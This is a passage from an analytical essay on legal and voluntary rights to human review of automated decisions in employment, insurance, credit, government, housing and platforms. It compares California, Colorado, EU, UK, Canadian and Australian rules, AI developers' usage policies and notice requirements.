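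SB 947 gives the employee no right to request a review. The only check it requires happens before the notice arrives, and the employee has no part in it. An employee whose scanner was broken for a week would have to explain this to the contact person, who has no duty under the act to reconsider the decision.

The check may also be weak. The employer can corroborate the output with personnel files or witness interviews, but it can equally use the data that produced the output. A manager could confirm a dismissal for low productivity by looking at the faulty scanner logs that prompted it. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) compares this with Amazon's defence of its warehouse system in 2019. The system generated warnings and terminations automatically, but the company pointed out that supervisors could override them. That power is hard to assess without knowing how often they used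 it.

The act became narrower in the legislature. Earlier drafts, collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), covered "workers" and the deactivation of accounts, and one let workers sue for damages. The final act covers employees, and the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with a penalty of $500 per violation. In the employee's favour, once someone shows that an automated system was used, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The act does not define "primarily", so employers will presumably dispute its meaning first.

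### Health insurance

Many health insurers now use software to check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows this but bars the software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. When the legislature passed the law, insurers already had to decide ordinary requests within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours.

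Colorado will have a similar rule from January 2027. *House Bill 26-1139* bars insurers from denying coverage for lack of medical necessity solely on the output of an AI system. A competent licensed professional must review and approve the denial. The insurer must also describe its oversight process to the state, including the reviewers' qualifications. Software may still speed up approvals, which is sensible because a patient whose treatment the software approves has nothing to contest.

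Both laws require human involvement before the decision. Review on request comes from older appeal rules, which apply to a denial however the insurer reached it. A patient can therefore appeal without knowing whether an algorithm was involved, while an applicant relying on Article 22 may never be able to prove that one was.

Under federal rules, a patient has at least 180 days to file an internal appeal with the insurer. The reviewer must not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to that decision. If the denial rested on medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a suitably trained health professional. The insurer has 72 hours to decide an urgent appeal. For other appeals, it has 30 days if the patient has not yet had the treatment and 60 days if they have.

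If the insurer refuses again, the patient can take many types of dispute to an independent review organisation, generally within four months. The organisation considers the case afresh and normally has 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases. Its decision binds the insurer. No general law on automated decisions offers anything comparable, and a lender in Frankfurt or Denver makes the final decision on a contested refusal unless the applicant goes to a regulator or a court.

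Independent review mainly covers denials that involve medical judgment, so a patient refused a treatment because the policy excludes it can usually appeal only to the insurer. Many large American employers pay their employees' medical costs themselves instead of buying insurance. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating these self-funded plans, so SB 1120 does not protect the employees in them.

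### Government

Canada's federal government applies to itself a *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, whose duties increase with the likely effect of the decision. Before using a system to make or support administrative decisions, a department must complete an assessment that places the system on one of four levels. These range from Level I, for decisions with little or no impact and brief, reversible effects, to Level IV, for decisions with very high impact and irreversible effects.

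At Levels I and II, the department may let the system decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. A department might automate the renewal of a routine permit, for example, but a person would have to make the final decision in a case that could separate a family for years. Requirements for explanations, outside scrutiny of the system and staff training become stricter as the level rises.

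The scheme usefully directs officials' time to where mistakes do most harm. Like any scheme that sorts decisions in advance, however, it assigns one level to a whole system, even though the same mistake can harm some people far more than others. A delayed payment that most recipients would barely notice could cause one of them to lose their home, and that person's case would still pass through a low-level system without anyone looking at it.

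The directive requires the department to tell people about any recourse they already have, but it does not create a review to catch such cases. The law on the particular benefit or permit determines who reviews the decision, by what deadline and with what powers. Some federal programmes already have a well-built procedure, with a full reconsideration followed by a tribunal. Others offer little recourse, and the directive does not add any. It applies only to federal bodies, so it does not cover most welfare payments, which the provinces run.

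The rules in the four sectors differ most in when a person must take part.

| Rule | Before the decision takes effect | Afterwards, on request | Time to answer a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | No requirement | Lender reviews the assessment and the decision | No fixed limit |
| US federal credit law | No requirement | Credit agency investigates disputed data | Usually 30 days |
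| EU Platform Work Directive | A person takes decisions on suspension and termination | Platform reviews the decision | Two weeks |
| Seattle's ordinance | Fair investigation and, usually, notice | Company reviews the deactivation | 14 days, with some extensions |
| California's SB 947 | A person corroborates the output | Description of the data only | No fixed limit |
| California's SB 1120 | A clinician decides on medical necessity | Ordinary insurance appeals | As for those appeals |
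| US health insurance appeals | No requirement | Insurer reviews, then an independent organisation | 72 hours to 60 days, then up to 45 days |
| Canada's directive | A person decides at Levels III and IV | Whatever recourse already exists | Depends on the programme |

### When a sector rule and a general law both apply

The EU's sector rules apply in addition to the GDPR. The European Commission proposed its credit rules to address problems specific to lending, such as unusual sources of data and opaque machine-learning assessments, "without diverging from the GDPR". A refused borrower can therefore cite both Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 18 of the credit rules. Data protection authorities also enforce the Platform Work Directive's articles on automated systems as far as data protection is concerned, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher maximum. The directive's article on review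 does not apply to workers who count as business users under a separate EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own complaint rules.

In California, an employer that sends the notices required by SB 947 need not send substantially similar ones under other state laws. However, an employer covered by the state's privacy act must still follow the privacy regulations on automated decisions, which set a stricter test of human involvement. A manager who corroborates a dismissal using only the system's own data might satisfy SB 947 but fail that test. The employee could then have a right to appeal under the privacy regulations.

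The rules in Colorado's act, SB 26-189, differ for almost every industry. Suppose that in 2027 software leads to one Colorado resident being refused a loan, a university place, car insurance and help with a hospital bill.

Loan applicants get the best protection. Colorado's earlier AI law exempted many banks and credit unions, and the 2026 act removed those exemptions, as the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* explains. The act makes one allowance for lenders. A notice sent under federal credit law also counts as the Colorado notice if it contains everything the Colorado act requires, so the lender needn't send a second one. The allowance doesn't extend to the section on correction and human review, so applicants can still request a human review that federal credit law doesn't provide, to the extent commercially reasonable.

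The same applicant might have less protection in California. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) points out that the Colorado act applies to sets of data that California's rules on automated decisions exempt. Lending is on California's list of covered fields, but the state's privacy act excludes much of the personal information that banks hold under federal financial privacy law, so the rules may not cover the data behind a bank's refusal.

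For the university place, the institution can rely on its existing procedures under FERPA, the federal student records law, but only if it offers a reasonable way for "a parent, guardian, or eligible student" to request correction of inaccurate data and, where applicable, reconsideration. This works for a current student who loses a scholarship but may not work for a rejected applicant, because FERPA gives rights over records only to people who have attended the institution. FERPA's procedure was also designed to correct records, not to reopen academic decisions. The act plainly covers enrolment decisions, so the legislature probably did not intend to leave out the people most affected by them, but a university could argue from the wording that it did.

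The refused driver gets still less, because the act defers to Colorado's separate statute on algorithms in insurance. That statute prohibits unfair discrimination but gives a refused customer no comparable right to a human review. If a model wrongly attributes a neighbour's three speeding convictions to the driver, that is not unfair discrimination in the usual sense, and the driver must rely on the insurer's goodwill or on other insurance law.

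The act's exemption for health care covers the hospital, but only partly covers its decisions about financial assistance. For those decisions, the hospital must describe the software's role and the types of information it relied on, and must explain how to request corrections and human review, "where applicable". That wording is a problem, because a hospital with no review procedure could decide that review is not applicable. The hospital can provide all this information in a general notice published in advance.

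Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, presents these provisions as new accommodations for regulated industries, while Goodwin emphasises that the act reaches further into finance and health care than the old one did. Both descriptions are accurate, because the legislature replaced broad exemptions with narrower allowances. The affected person loses far less under the allowance for lenders than under the one for insurers.

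### Fit, expertise and deadlines against gaps

Sector rules fit their decisions better than general ones. A courier whose account has been closed, or a patient whose insurer has refused to pay, can ask for a review without having to know what "solely automated" means. The Consumer Credit Directive still ties review to automated processing, but it sets the threshold so low that most modern lending should qualify.

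The argument from expertise is good in health care but weaker elsewhere. A clinician can see that a patient's unusual history makes a standard treatment dangerous, which a general complaints officer would probably miss. The credit and platform directives don't require reviewers to have a comparable qualification. Our loan applicant needs only a reviewer willing to read a letter confirming that the debt no longer exists, which takes no special expertise.

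Deadlines are also an argument for sector rules, though a limited one. Health insurance has precise time limits that depend on how urgent the case is, and a two-week limit will cover app workers wherever the directive takes effect. But the EU's detailed rule for credit sets no deadline.

The main objection to sector rules is that they leave some people out. A courier in Seattle can challenge a deactivation, a courier in Los Angeles who works as an independent contractor gets nothing from SB 947, and a courier in Paris has to wait for parliament to act. These differences have little to do with how badly each courier needs the account back. Tenants are worse off still, because none of the rules described here was written for rental applicants rejected by a landlord's software. They must rely on a general law, which may not exist where they live.

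This objection is serious when a sector rule replaces the general right, but much less so when the rule adds to it. Replacement is usually justified on the ground that operators should not have to run two procedures for the same decision. That concern is fair, but Colorado addresses it for lenders by letting one notice serve two laws while keeping the right to review. The state could have treated insurers the same way. They would have needed an additional review procedure, but many already have staff who reconsider disputed decisions.

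## When operators choose to offer review themselves

A landlord whose software rejects a rental applicant often has no legal duty to review the decision. If the applicant objects, the landlord can ignore the objection or ask an employee to reconsider, and so can any other operator whose decisions fall outside the general laws and the sector rules. The landlord can easily see what the employee's time costs, but the benefit of a review is harder to estimate because the landlord doesn't know how many good tenants the software has rejected.

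Some operators have a narrower choice, because a law requires them to offer something but lets them decide what.

### California's opt-out or appeal

From 1 January 2027, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA)'s *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require a business to let people opt out of automated technology that makes significant decisions about them. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. CPPA announced the regulations in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), giving businesses about fifteen months to prepare.

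To use this exception, a business must meet all of the following conditions:

- It designates a human reviewer, who must review and analyse the system's output and any other information relevant to changing the decision.
- The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output of the system that made the decision.
- The reviewer has authority to change the decision on the basis of that analysis.
- The reviewer considers the information that the person submits in support of the appeal. Consulting other sources is optional.
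- The business clearly describes how to appeal and enables the person to send information to the reviewer.
- The appeal is easy to make, takes minimal steps and follows the state's general rules on how businesses accept privacy requests.
- Messages about the appeal are easy to read, available in the necessary languages and reasonably accessible to people with disabilities.
- The business follows the state's rules on verifying the identity of the person appealing.
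- It confirms receipt within 10 business days and responds within 45 calendar days. It can take up to 90 days in total if it tells the person that it needs longer and explains why.

The business must also mention the appeal in the notice it gives people before using the system.

These conditions set strict requirements for the reviewer, but they don't require the reviewer to give reasons or the business to put the decision on hold during an appeal. Without a hold, a rental applicant could win after 90 days and find that someone else has moved in.

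A business that offers an opt-out instead must provide at least two ways to opt out, and if it deals with people online, it must include a link in its notice. It can't require an account or a verified identity. If someone opts out before the system has processed their data, the business must not start processing it. If they opt out later, the business must stop within 15 business days and tell its suppliers to do the same.

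| | Opt-out | Human appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to use it | People who distrust the system, including many it would have approved | People who dislike the result |
| What the business needs | Another way to make the whole decision | A competent reviewer with authority to change the decision |
| Identity check | Only what the business needs to carry out the request | Full verification |
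| What the person gets | A decision made without that system | A second look at the system's decision |

Whether opt-outs or appeals take less staff time depends on how many people use each. Suppose a property company receives 10,000 rental applications a year and its software refuses 3,000 of them. If 5% of all applicants opt out and each manual decision takes 40 minutes, the company needs about 333 hours of staff time. If 10% of the refused applicants appeal and each appeal takes half an hour, it needs 150 hours. If only 1% opt out, the opt-outs take about 67 hours, less than the appeals, although the company still has to keep a manual process ready for them. The company could also avoid both duties by having a qualified person properly consider every application, but even at ten minutes each, that would take almost 1,700 hours.

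An appeal is probably more useful to most people than an opt-out. Few applicants expect the software to make a mistake about them, and by the time they find out, an opt-out may not help. The regulations require the business to stop processing the person's data with that system, but they don't expressly require it to make the earlier decision again.

An opt-out is better than an appeal for someone who objects to the processing itself. An employee who doesn't want software to infer their mood from their voice gains little from an appeal, because by then the software has already done it. Opting out also carries a risk, because the manual process may be slower or no more accurate. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2025) therefore welcomed a requirement to tell people how the business would decide if they opted out.

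One commenter asked CPPA to require an opt-out even when a business offered an appeal. CPPA refused because it wanted to leave businesses some flexibility in how they address people's concerns, according to *FSOR Appendix B*, its published replies to comments. Businesses wanted looser rules. One commenter called the conditions for the reviewer overly restrictive, and another argued that, in hiring and employment, offering an appeal to a qualified person is equivalent to offering a complete opt-out.

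The second comment is wrong for a landlord who accepts 70% of applicants, since satisfied tenants don't appeal. It is more persuasive for an employer who rejects nine candidates in ten, because almost everyone has a reason to appeal. But the final regulations largely exempt that employer. A business does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal for hiring or admission decisions if it uses the system solely to assess the person's ability to do the work or the course, and if the system works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers the allocation of work and pay.

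The CPPA explains that an opt-out may not be feasible when, for example, an employer hires people for work on the same day. It declined to extend the hiring exception to dismissals because a business is unlikely to dismiss so many people in one day that an opt-out becomes unworkable. This reasoning explains the lack of an opt-out better than the lack of an appeal, since a warehouse that fills shifts by the hour could still reconsider a rejected worker before the following week.

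The exception also became easier to claim. The 2024 draft would have required the employer to evaluate the system and adopt policies, procedures and training to make sure it worked and did not discriminate. The final text requires only that the system work and not unlawfully discriminate. One critic complained that employers could now just declare their systems compliant. CPPA correctly replied that a business must actually comply, but a rejected candidate has no easy way to check whether it does.

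California's rules therefore leave much to the operator's discretion. *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the CPPA also removed insurance and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions, to simplify matters for businesses. Under these regulations, an insurer or an employer that reviews such decisions does so by choice.

### Frameworks that recommend review

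Several governments and international bodies encourage operators to offer review without requiring it. The most specific guidance is the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). The framework, now in its second edition (2020), is for private organisations that deploy AI at scale.

Singapore's Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework suggests that organisations consider a "decision review channel", through which people can request a review of AI decisions that materially affected them. If the decision was fully automated, the framework treats human review as reasonable. Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) lists the channel among the framework's suggestions for building trust, along with telling people how the organisation uses AI and how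 it has reduced the risks.

Organisations need only "consider" a channel to follow the framework, so they can decide against offering one. They can assess themselves using PDPC's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework*, but this is not an independent assessment. The framework sets no deadline comparable to California's 45 days.

Other frameworks are firmer in tone or less specific about the remedy. Australia's AI Ethics Principles (2019) state that there "should" be a timely process for challenging a system that significantly affects someone, but they are also voluntary and don't specify that a person must run the process. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, recommends that organisations set up ways for affected people to report problems and appeal outcomes, and use what they learn when evaluating the system. The OECD's Recommendation on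 Artificial Intelligence (2019) focuses on giving people enough information to challenge an outcome. An operator could follow that advice by explaining the decision to our loan applicant, yet still provide nobody to hear a challenge.

These documents are most useful to an operator that already wants to offer review. They can also help an employee persuade a finance director that review is normal practice. They do very little for a person affected by a decision if the operator isn't interested in offering review.

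### What AI developers require of their customers

Operators face some pressure from the companies that supply their AI models. These companies write usage policies into their contracts and can withdraw access from a customer who breaks the policy.

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include employment, housing, education, credit and insurance. The rule would appear to cover both the landlord and the lender if they built their systems on OpenAI's models. But it doesn't specify when the review must happen. An operator could read it as allowing review only on appeal, although the more natural reading is that a person must review the decision before it takes effect.

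Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets additional requirements for high-risk uses. According to the *Usage Policy Update*, these include legal, financial and employment-related uses of its model Claude, which require "human-in-the-loop oversight and AI disclosure". An archived version of the policy was more explicit about timing, requiring that content for consumers be "reviewed by a qualified professional in that field prior to dissemination".

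This is human involvement, but not the human review an affected person would want. An Anthropic customer could comply with the contract by having a qualified underwriter approve every refusal in advance, and then ignore every objection. The requirement may still prevent mistakes, since a professional who reads the loan file might notice that the debt record is two years old.

In the same update, Anthropic clarified that the requirements apply when the model's output is "consumer-facing", and not to dealings between businesses. That distinction is hard to apply to lending. If Claude writes an assessment that only the lender's underwriter reads, a consumer still receives the refusal that follows.

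The developers check compliance themselves. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes the company's Trust and Safety Team responsible for detecting and monitoring violations. Such a team may be able to tell from a customer's requests that a landlord is using the model to screen tenants. Whether a letting agent read the result before the rejection went out is much harder to tell, because that happens in the landlord's office. The rejected tenant could tell the developer that nobody had read it, but would first have to know which developer's model the landlord used.

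Developers also make decisions about their own users, such as suspending accounts that appear to break their rules. Under OpenAI's terms of use, people who think the company suspended or closed their account in error can appeal through its support team. Anthropic provides an appeal form for users whose accounts it has disabled and publishes figures on the appeals it receives.

An operator can invite appeals without promising that a person will read them or that anyone will answer by a particular date. That may be tolerable for someone who used their account to plan meals, but a freelance programmer who loses an account in the middle of a client's project needs an answer within days. In the EU or the UK, that programmer might also have a legal right to human intervention.

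### Is a review worth offering?

The best reason to offer review is that it finds mistakes the operator would otherwise miss. If our applicant wrote to the lender about the debt, the lender would have a reason to look for other refusals based on the same outdated records. Some of the people it refused would have been profitable customers.

A lack of requests is weaker evidence that a model works well. People may not ask for a review if they don't know why they were refused or have never won a dispute with a bank. A lender that receives four requests in a year might have an excellent model, or its request form might be very hard to find.

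Review may also increase trust, as Singapore's framework assumes. This seems plausible, but it depends on how operators treat the people who ask for review. A customer who sends in three documents and receives a standard letter the next morning will probably trust the operator less than before.

Lawyers may disagree about whether review reduces the risk of litigation. An applicant who gets the loan after review has little reason to sue. But each overturned refusal is a written record of the operator's mistake, and a claimant alleging discrimination could use many such records as evidence. I expect the first effect to matter more in ordinary cases, since most refused applicants would rather get the loan than sue.

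An operator that works in several places has a further reason to offer review, because it may need reviewers anyway. A property company that must review adverse decisions in Colorado, for example, would do well to choose the appeal in California and run one process for both states. That process would have to meet California's conditions, which do not include Colorado's "commercially reasonable" limit. Extending the offer to tenants in a state with no such law would then require only the time to handle the additional requests.

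The main argument against voluntary review is the staff time it takes. Half an hour of a trained employee's time is reasonable for a decision about a home or a loan but excessive for a disputed £3 discount, so a voluntary scheme needs some threshold. Commenters told CPPA that both opt-outs and manual appeals would be very difficult to implement in lending. CPPA kept both, pointing out that its rules apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement.

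Delay can also make a review pointless. A landlord can't leave a flat empty for six weeks while someone reconsiders a rejected applicant, but could offer the next comparable flat to an applicant whose review succeeds.

Some people will try to game the process. They may learn which explanations reviewers accept, or appeal every refusal in the hope of getting a generous reviewer. Asking for evidence deals with much of this, but it does less about the subtler unfairness that persistent and articulate people will get more out of any review than those who give up after the first letter.

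Fraud controls raise the hardest problem, because an operator that explains exactly why it blocked a payment also teaches a fraudster how to avoid the next block. CPPA explained at the time that its 2024 draft exempted some systems used solely for security, fraud prevention and safety from the opt-out. The final rules dropped that exemption, and several commenters wanted it back. CPPA answered that the narrower scope of the rules had made the exemption unnecessary. It also pointed to the appeal exception and to a business's right to deny opt-out requests that it reasonably believes are fraudulent.

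An appeal suits fraud controls better than an opt-out, which fraudsters could use to avoid screening. With an appeal, the system still screens everyone, and anyone who appeals has to prove who they are. The rules also let a business withhold details that would compromise its fraud prevention, so an honest customer can get an account back without learning what triggered the block. But that customer has to guess which documents might help. The reviewer should allow for this, for instance by asking for a specific document without saying why.

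On balance, operators have good reason to offer review of decisions that greatly affect a person, even when they need to keep some of their reasons secret. They have much less reason to offer it for trivial decisions made in large numbers.

### When a promise becomes binding

An operator that advertises a voluntary review may have to provide it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false promise about a company's own practices can be deceptive. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by promising that their messages would disappear. A lender would risk similar charges if it advertised that "a person will reconsider any refusal" but sent every request back through its model.

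However, the promise must matter to consumers' choices, and a sentence on a help page that nobody reads before applying may not meet that requirement. Individuals can't sue under the federal act, but they may have a claim under state consumer law, or for breach of contract if the promise appears in the terms they accepted.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader can mislead consumers by breaking a voluntary code of conduct it claims to follow. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect consumers' decisions. A code that promised human review within 14 days could meet that test, but one that asked members to "consider" a review channel almost certainly would not. The directive protects only consumers, so it does not cover a rejected job applicant.

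As a side effect of these rules, an operator that makes a precise promise takes on more legal risk than one that makes a vague promise or none. A cautious lawyer will change "we will review your case within 14 days" to "we may review decisions where appropriate", and the applicant will be worse off.

In California, a business can choose to offer an appeal instead of an opt-out, but it must then meet every condition of the exception. If its reviewer has no authority to change decisions, the exception doesn't apply, and the business has broken the law by failing to offer an opt-out. It can withdraw the appeal only if it provides the opt-out or can rely on another exception.

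A purely voluntary scheme has no such fallback. The operator can end it, restrict it to certain customers, or leave its web page up while moving the reviewers to other work. Operators will be most tempted to do this when requests suddenly rise, which may well be because the system has started making more mistakes. Someone who chose a lender partly because it promised review could then be refused a loan a week after the lender withdrew the promise, and would have no regulator to ask for a reviewer. An operator that wants people to rely on its scheme can promise in its contracts that anyone who applies while the scheme is open may use it, even if the scheme closes before the decision arrives.

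## Telling people which decisions can be reviewed and how

People can use a review procedure only if they know about it, whether the law requires it or an operator offers it voluntarily. Operators can inform them in a public statement, in a notice before or with the decision, or in answer to a question. The refused loan applicant needs different information at each point. While filling in the form, the applicant may need to know only that software will decide. After the refusal, the applicant needs to know that an unpaid debt lowered the score, and where to send proof of payment.

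Laws differ in which of these points they choose, and some of the notices they require don't have to mention review at all.

| Rule | When the person gets the information | Must it cover review? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: privacy policy, from 10 December 2026 | At any time, in a public document | No |
| California: pre-use notice, from 1 January 2027 | At or before the collection of data | Yes, or an opt-out |
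| Colorado: general notice, from 1 January 2027 | Before the software influences the decision | No |
| Colorado: adverse outcome notice, from 1 January 2027 | Within 30 days after the decision | Yes |
| UK: information about decisions | With the decision, according to the draft guidance | Yes |
| EU: Digital Services Act, Article 17 | No later than the start of the restriction | Yes, where a remedy exists |
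| EU: GDPR, Article 15 | On request, normally within a month | No |

### Public statements and early notices

Australia requires organisations to disclose automated decisions in their privacy policies. This new duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The policy must cover the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they contribute to.

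An Australian lender could comply by stating that its software uses credit history and income to decide loan applications. Our applicant would learn nothing from this about the old debt or any way to challenge the refusal. The duty is still useful because a regulator or consumer group can read the policies of fifty lenders and find out which of them let software decide alone.

Colorado's older privacy act requires more detail from operators that profile people for significant decisions. The Colorado Department of Law's *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-9.03* requires them to explain the logic of the profiling in non-technical language and describe any human involvement. If anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias, operators must also disclose the evaluation and its outcome. This could help someone judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, although a system that is accurate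 on average can still be wrong about one applicant.

The National Law Review's *California Set to Implement New Privacy Regulations* (2025) explains that a business in California must give its notice at or before the point when it collects the data it plans to process. If it already holds the data for another purpose, it must give notice before the new processing. The business must state a specific purpose for using the system, and "to make a significant decision" is too generic. It must also explain which categories of personal information affect the output and what kind of output the system produces. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the business must tell people whether the output is the only factor in the decision, what part any human plays, and how it will decide if they opt out.

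Colorado's new act requires much less before the decision. The operator has to tell people that it uses the technology and how to find out more. A prominent public notice near the point of interaction is enough, so a lender could put a link beside the application's submit button.

The two states probably differ because they offer different rights. A Californian may need the details in time to opt out, whereas the Colorado act offers no opt-out and gives the details only to people with an adverse outcome. Colorado's timing makes more sense for review. Few applicants will study the procedure for challenging a refusal they don't expect, and a notice written for every applicant can't mention one applicant's debt.

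### What should come with the decision

After an adverse outcome, a Colorado operator has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, explain how to get more information, and set out the rights to correction and human review. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) specifies what the description must contain:

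- the principal reasons for the outcome, for which a reference to "internal standards or policies" is insufficient;
- any inference behind those reasons, with the personal data that produced it;
- any score behind those reasons, such as a predicted risk of property damage of 82 out of 100;
- any fact that triggered an automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580;
- any missing information that led to the outcome, and what the operator would have needed;
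- the role of any human reviewers;
- the effective date, if there is one.

An operator that can't explain how its software influenced the decision would break the rule. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that operators that buy their systems may need explanations of individual decisions that their vendors don't currently supply. The act requires developers to give operators the information they reasonably need for these notices, but it protects the developers' trade secrets. A lender would do well to ask, before it licenses a model, what it will be able to tell a refused applicant.

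The draft requires less detail than it first appears to, because it accepts "credit score and length of employment", and even "health condition information", as a specific reason. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on the rules in October 2026, shows why such categories aren't enough. A job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. If told that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can question the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or the inference it drew.

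Our loan applicant has the same difficulty with "credit score". The applicant can probably guess that the score was low, but needs to know about the debt. The draft also accepts the reasons in a lender's federal credit notice, and that notice can serve as the Colorado notice too. The detailed rules on scores and inferences would therefore not apply to the refusal letter, although the applicant could still get the score by asking for the personal data behind the decision.

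The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 puts more weight on the individual case. A British operator should identify the factors that contributed to the decision, and disclose whether it used profiling and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. That last disclosure would lead our applicant to the credit reference agency. The operator can't just repeat its privacy notice. It must also explain how to obtain human intervention, and should do so when it gives the decision. A prospective tenant in Denver might wait 30 days for the same information, and the flat would no longer be available by then.

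The ICO also says that clear notices can save operators work, because people who don't understand a decision may ask for a review just to find out what happened.

Online platforms in the EU have a separate duty. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (2022), a hosting service that removes or demotes someone's content, cuts off their payments or suspends their account must send a statement of reasons. The duty covers restrictions for illegal content or a breach of the service's terms, whether a person or software made the decision. The statement must include:

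- the type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the countries it covers;
- the facts behind the decision;
- any use of automated means to find the content or make the decision;
- the law or contract term that the service relied on, and why the content breaches it;
- the available remedies, such as an internal complaint, an out-of-court dispute body or a court.

The information must be as precise as reasonably possible and must let the user pursue the available remedies effectively. A photographer with 200 pictures online can't usefully contest a breach of "community standards" without knowing which picture caused it. The duty doesn't apply to deceptive commercial content sent in high volume, where individual statements would mostly help spammers.

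### Answers on request, and the Austrian phone contract

Someone who receives a poor notice can ask for more information. Under the Colorado act, the operator must identify the system and its developer, and disclose the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The August draft would make this information available immediately through a link or a free phone line, without an identity check. Providing the scores and other data about a particular person could take up to 45 days. Californians can ask how the system processed their information, what the outcome was, and how the business used the output. The business has up to 90 days to answer, as it does for an appeal.

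Businesses object most to naming their sources. Colorado's October draft requires the names of data brokers, courts, schools and other sources, and presumes that operators know where their suppliers got the data. On behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw argues that the act requires only "types, categories, and sources", and that tracing every source may be impossible for operators that make many decisions. The Chamber would let operators disclose categories, such as "public records", instead of names.

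Identifying the sources of data is difficult when the data have passed through several brokers, but a rental applicant whom a broker has confused with someone else needs the broker's name to get the record corrected. The Chamber's fallback proposal, naming only the operator's direct supplier, is more reasonable, since the applicant could at least start there. The Chamber also objects to disclosing scores because people could use them to reverse-engineer a model. That risk seems small with one applicant's score and larger when an organised group submits hundreds of varied applications.

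The leading European case on these questions is C-203/22, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025 after a dispute lasting years. A mobile operator had refused a customer in Austria a phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked the credit company for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Article 15 of the GDPR guarantees, and the company invoked its trade secrets.

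The court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

For our applicant, such an explanation might read, "Without the unpaid debt, your score would have been above our threshold." This would be useful because it identifies the fact to dispute. But a lender could usually choose among several true statements of this kind. If it wrote instead that the applicant would have succeeded with £9,000 more income, the applicant would not learn about the debt. An operator that explains decisions this way should therefore start with the data that counted most against the applicant.

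Under the court's ruling, a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides on access. A national law can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision generally did.

In Colorado, the operator initially decides what is secret and must tell the person that it has withheld something. California lets businesses leave trade secrets out of the pre-use notice. The European procedure protects better against exaggerated claims of secrecy, but it is slow, and few people would pursue it over a phone contract. In most cases, a useful explanation shouldn't need any secrets. The lender can mention the old debt without revealing the weights in its model.

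### How conditions keep out valid requests

Operators also need to say which decisions qualify for review, who may ask for one, by when, on what grounds, with what evidence and at what cost. Any of these conditions can exclude someone with a good case. People should also know whether the decision takes effect during the review and what the reviewer can do about the decision.

If a lender offers review only of "solely automated decisions", some applicants will wrongly conclude that they don't qualify. The lender should tell applicants who are refused that they can ask for a review of the refusal.

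Rules about who may request a review usually exist to keep out impostors, but they also exclude people who need help, such as a disabled tenant whose sister handles the paperwork. The Colorado draft recognises legally authorised guardians, but the sister may not be one. The draft also bars operators from making people open a new account to submit a request, but lets them require people to use an existing one. A customer whose bank has just closed the account and disabled the login can't submit a request that way.

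Time limits save operators from reopening very old cases, but the starting date matters. The Colorado draft treats notification as complete when the operator delivers the notice to the last known address. If a company allowed 30 days from then, a tenant who had recently moved could lose the chance to ask for a review before reading the letter. A limit can also expire while the person waits for information. An applicant who had 30 days to ask for a review but had to wait 45 days for the data behind the decision would have to challenge the refusal before finding out whether the data was wrong. The Digital Services Act avoids most of these problems by giving users of most platforms at least six months to complain.

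Narrow grounds for review are harder to notice. A form that accepts only "incorrect information" suits our applicant, but not the Colorado tenant whom the software expected to miss rent despite a perfect record. The Colorado act's right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores, and an operator might wrongly apply that exclusion to review. Thornhill's comment rightly separates correcting a fact from questioning an operator's reliance on a score. The August draft would require a request form that lets people explain why they want a review and what they contest.

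An honest applicant may be unable to supply the documents demanded, for instance if the company that collected the debt no longer exists. For corrections, the August draft sensibly requires the operator to explain why it needs a document. If the operator got the data from someone else and has nothing to support the data, the person's word is enough. The opposite problem is a form with no room for evidence. In October 2025, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users support their appeals with explanations or evidence.

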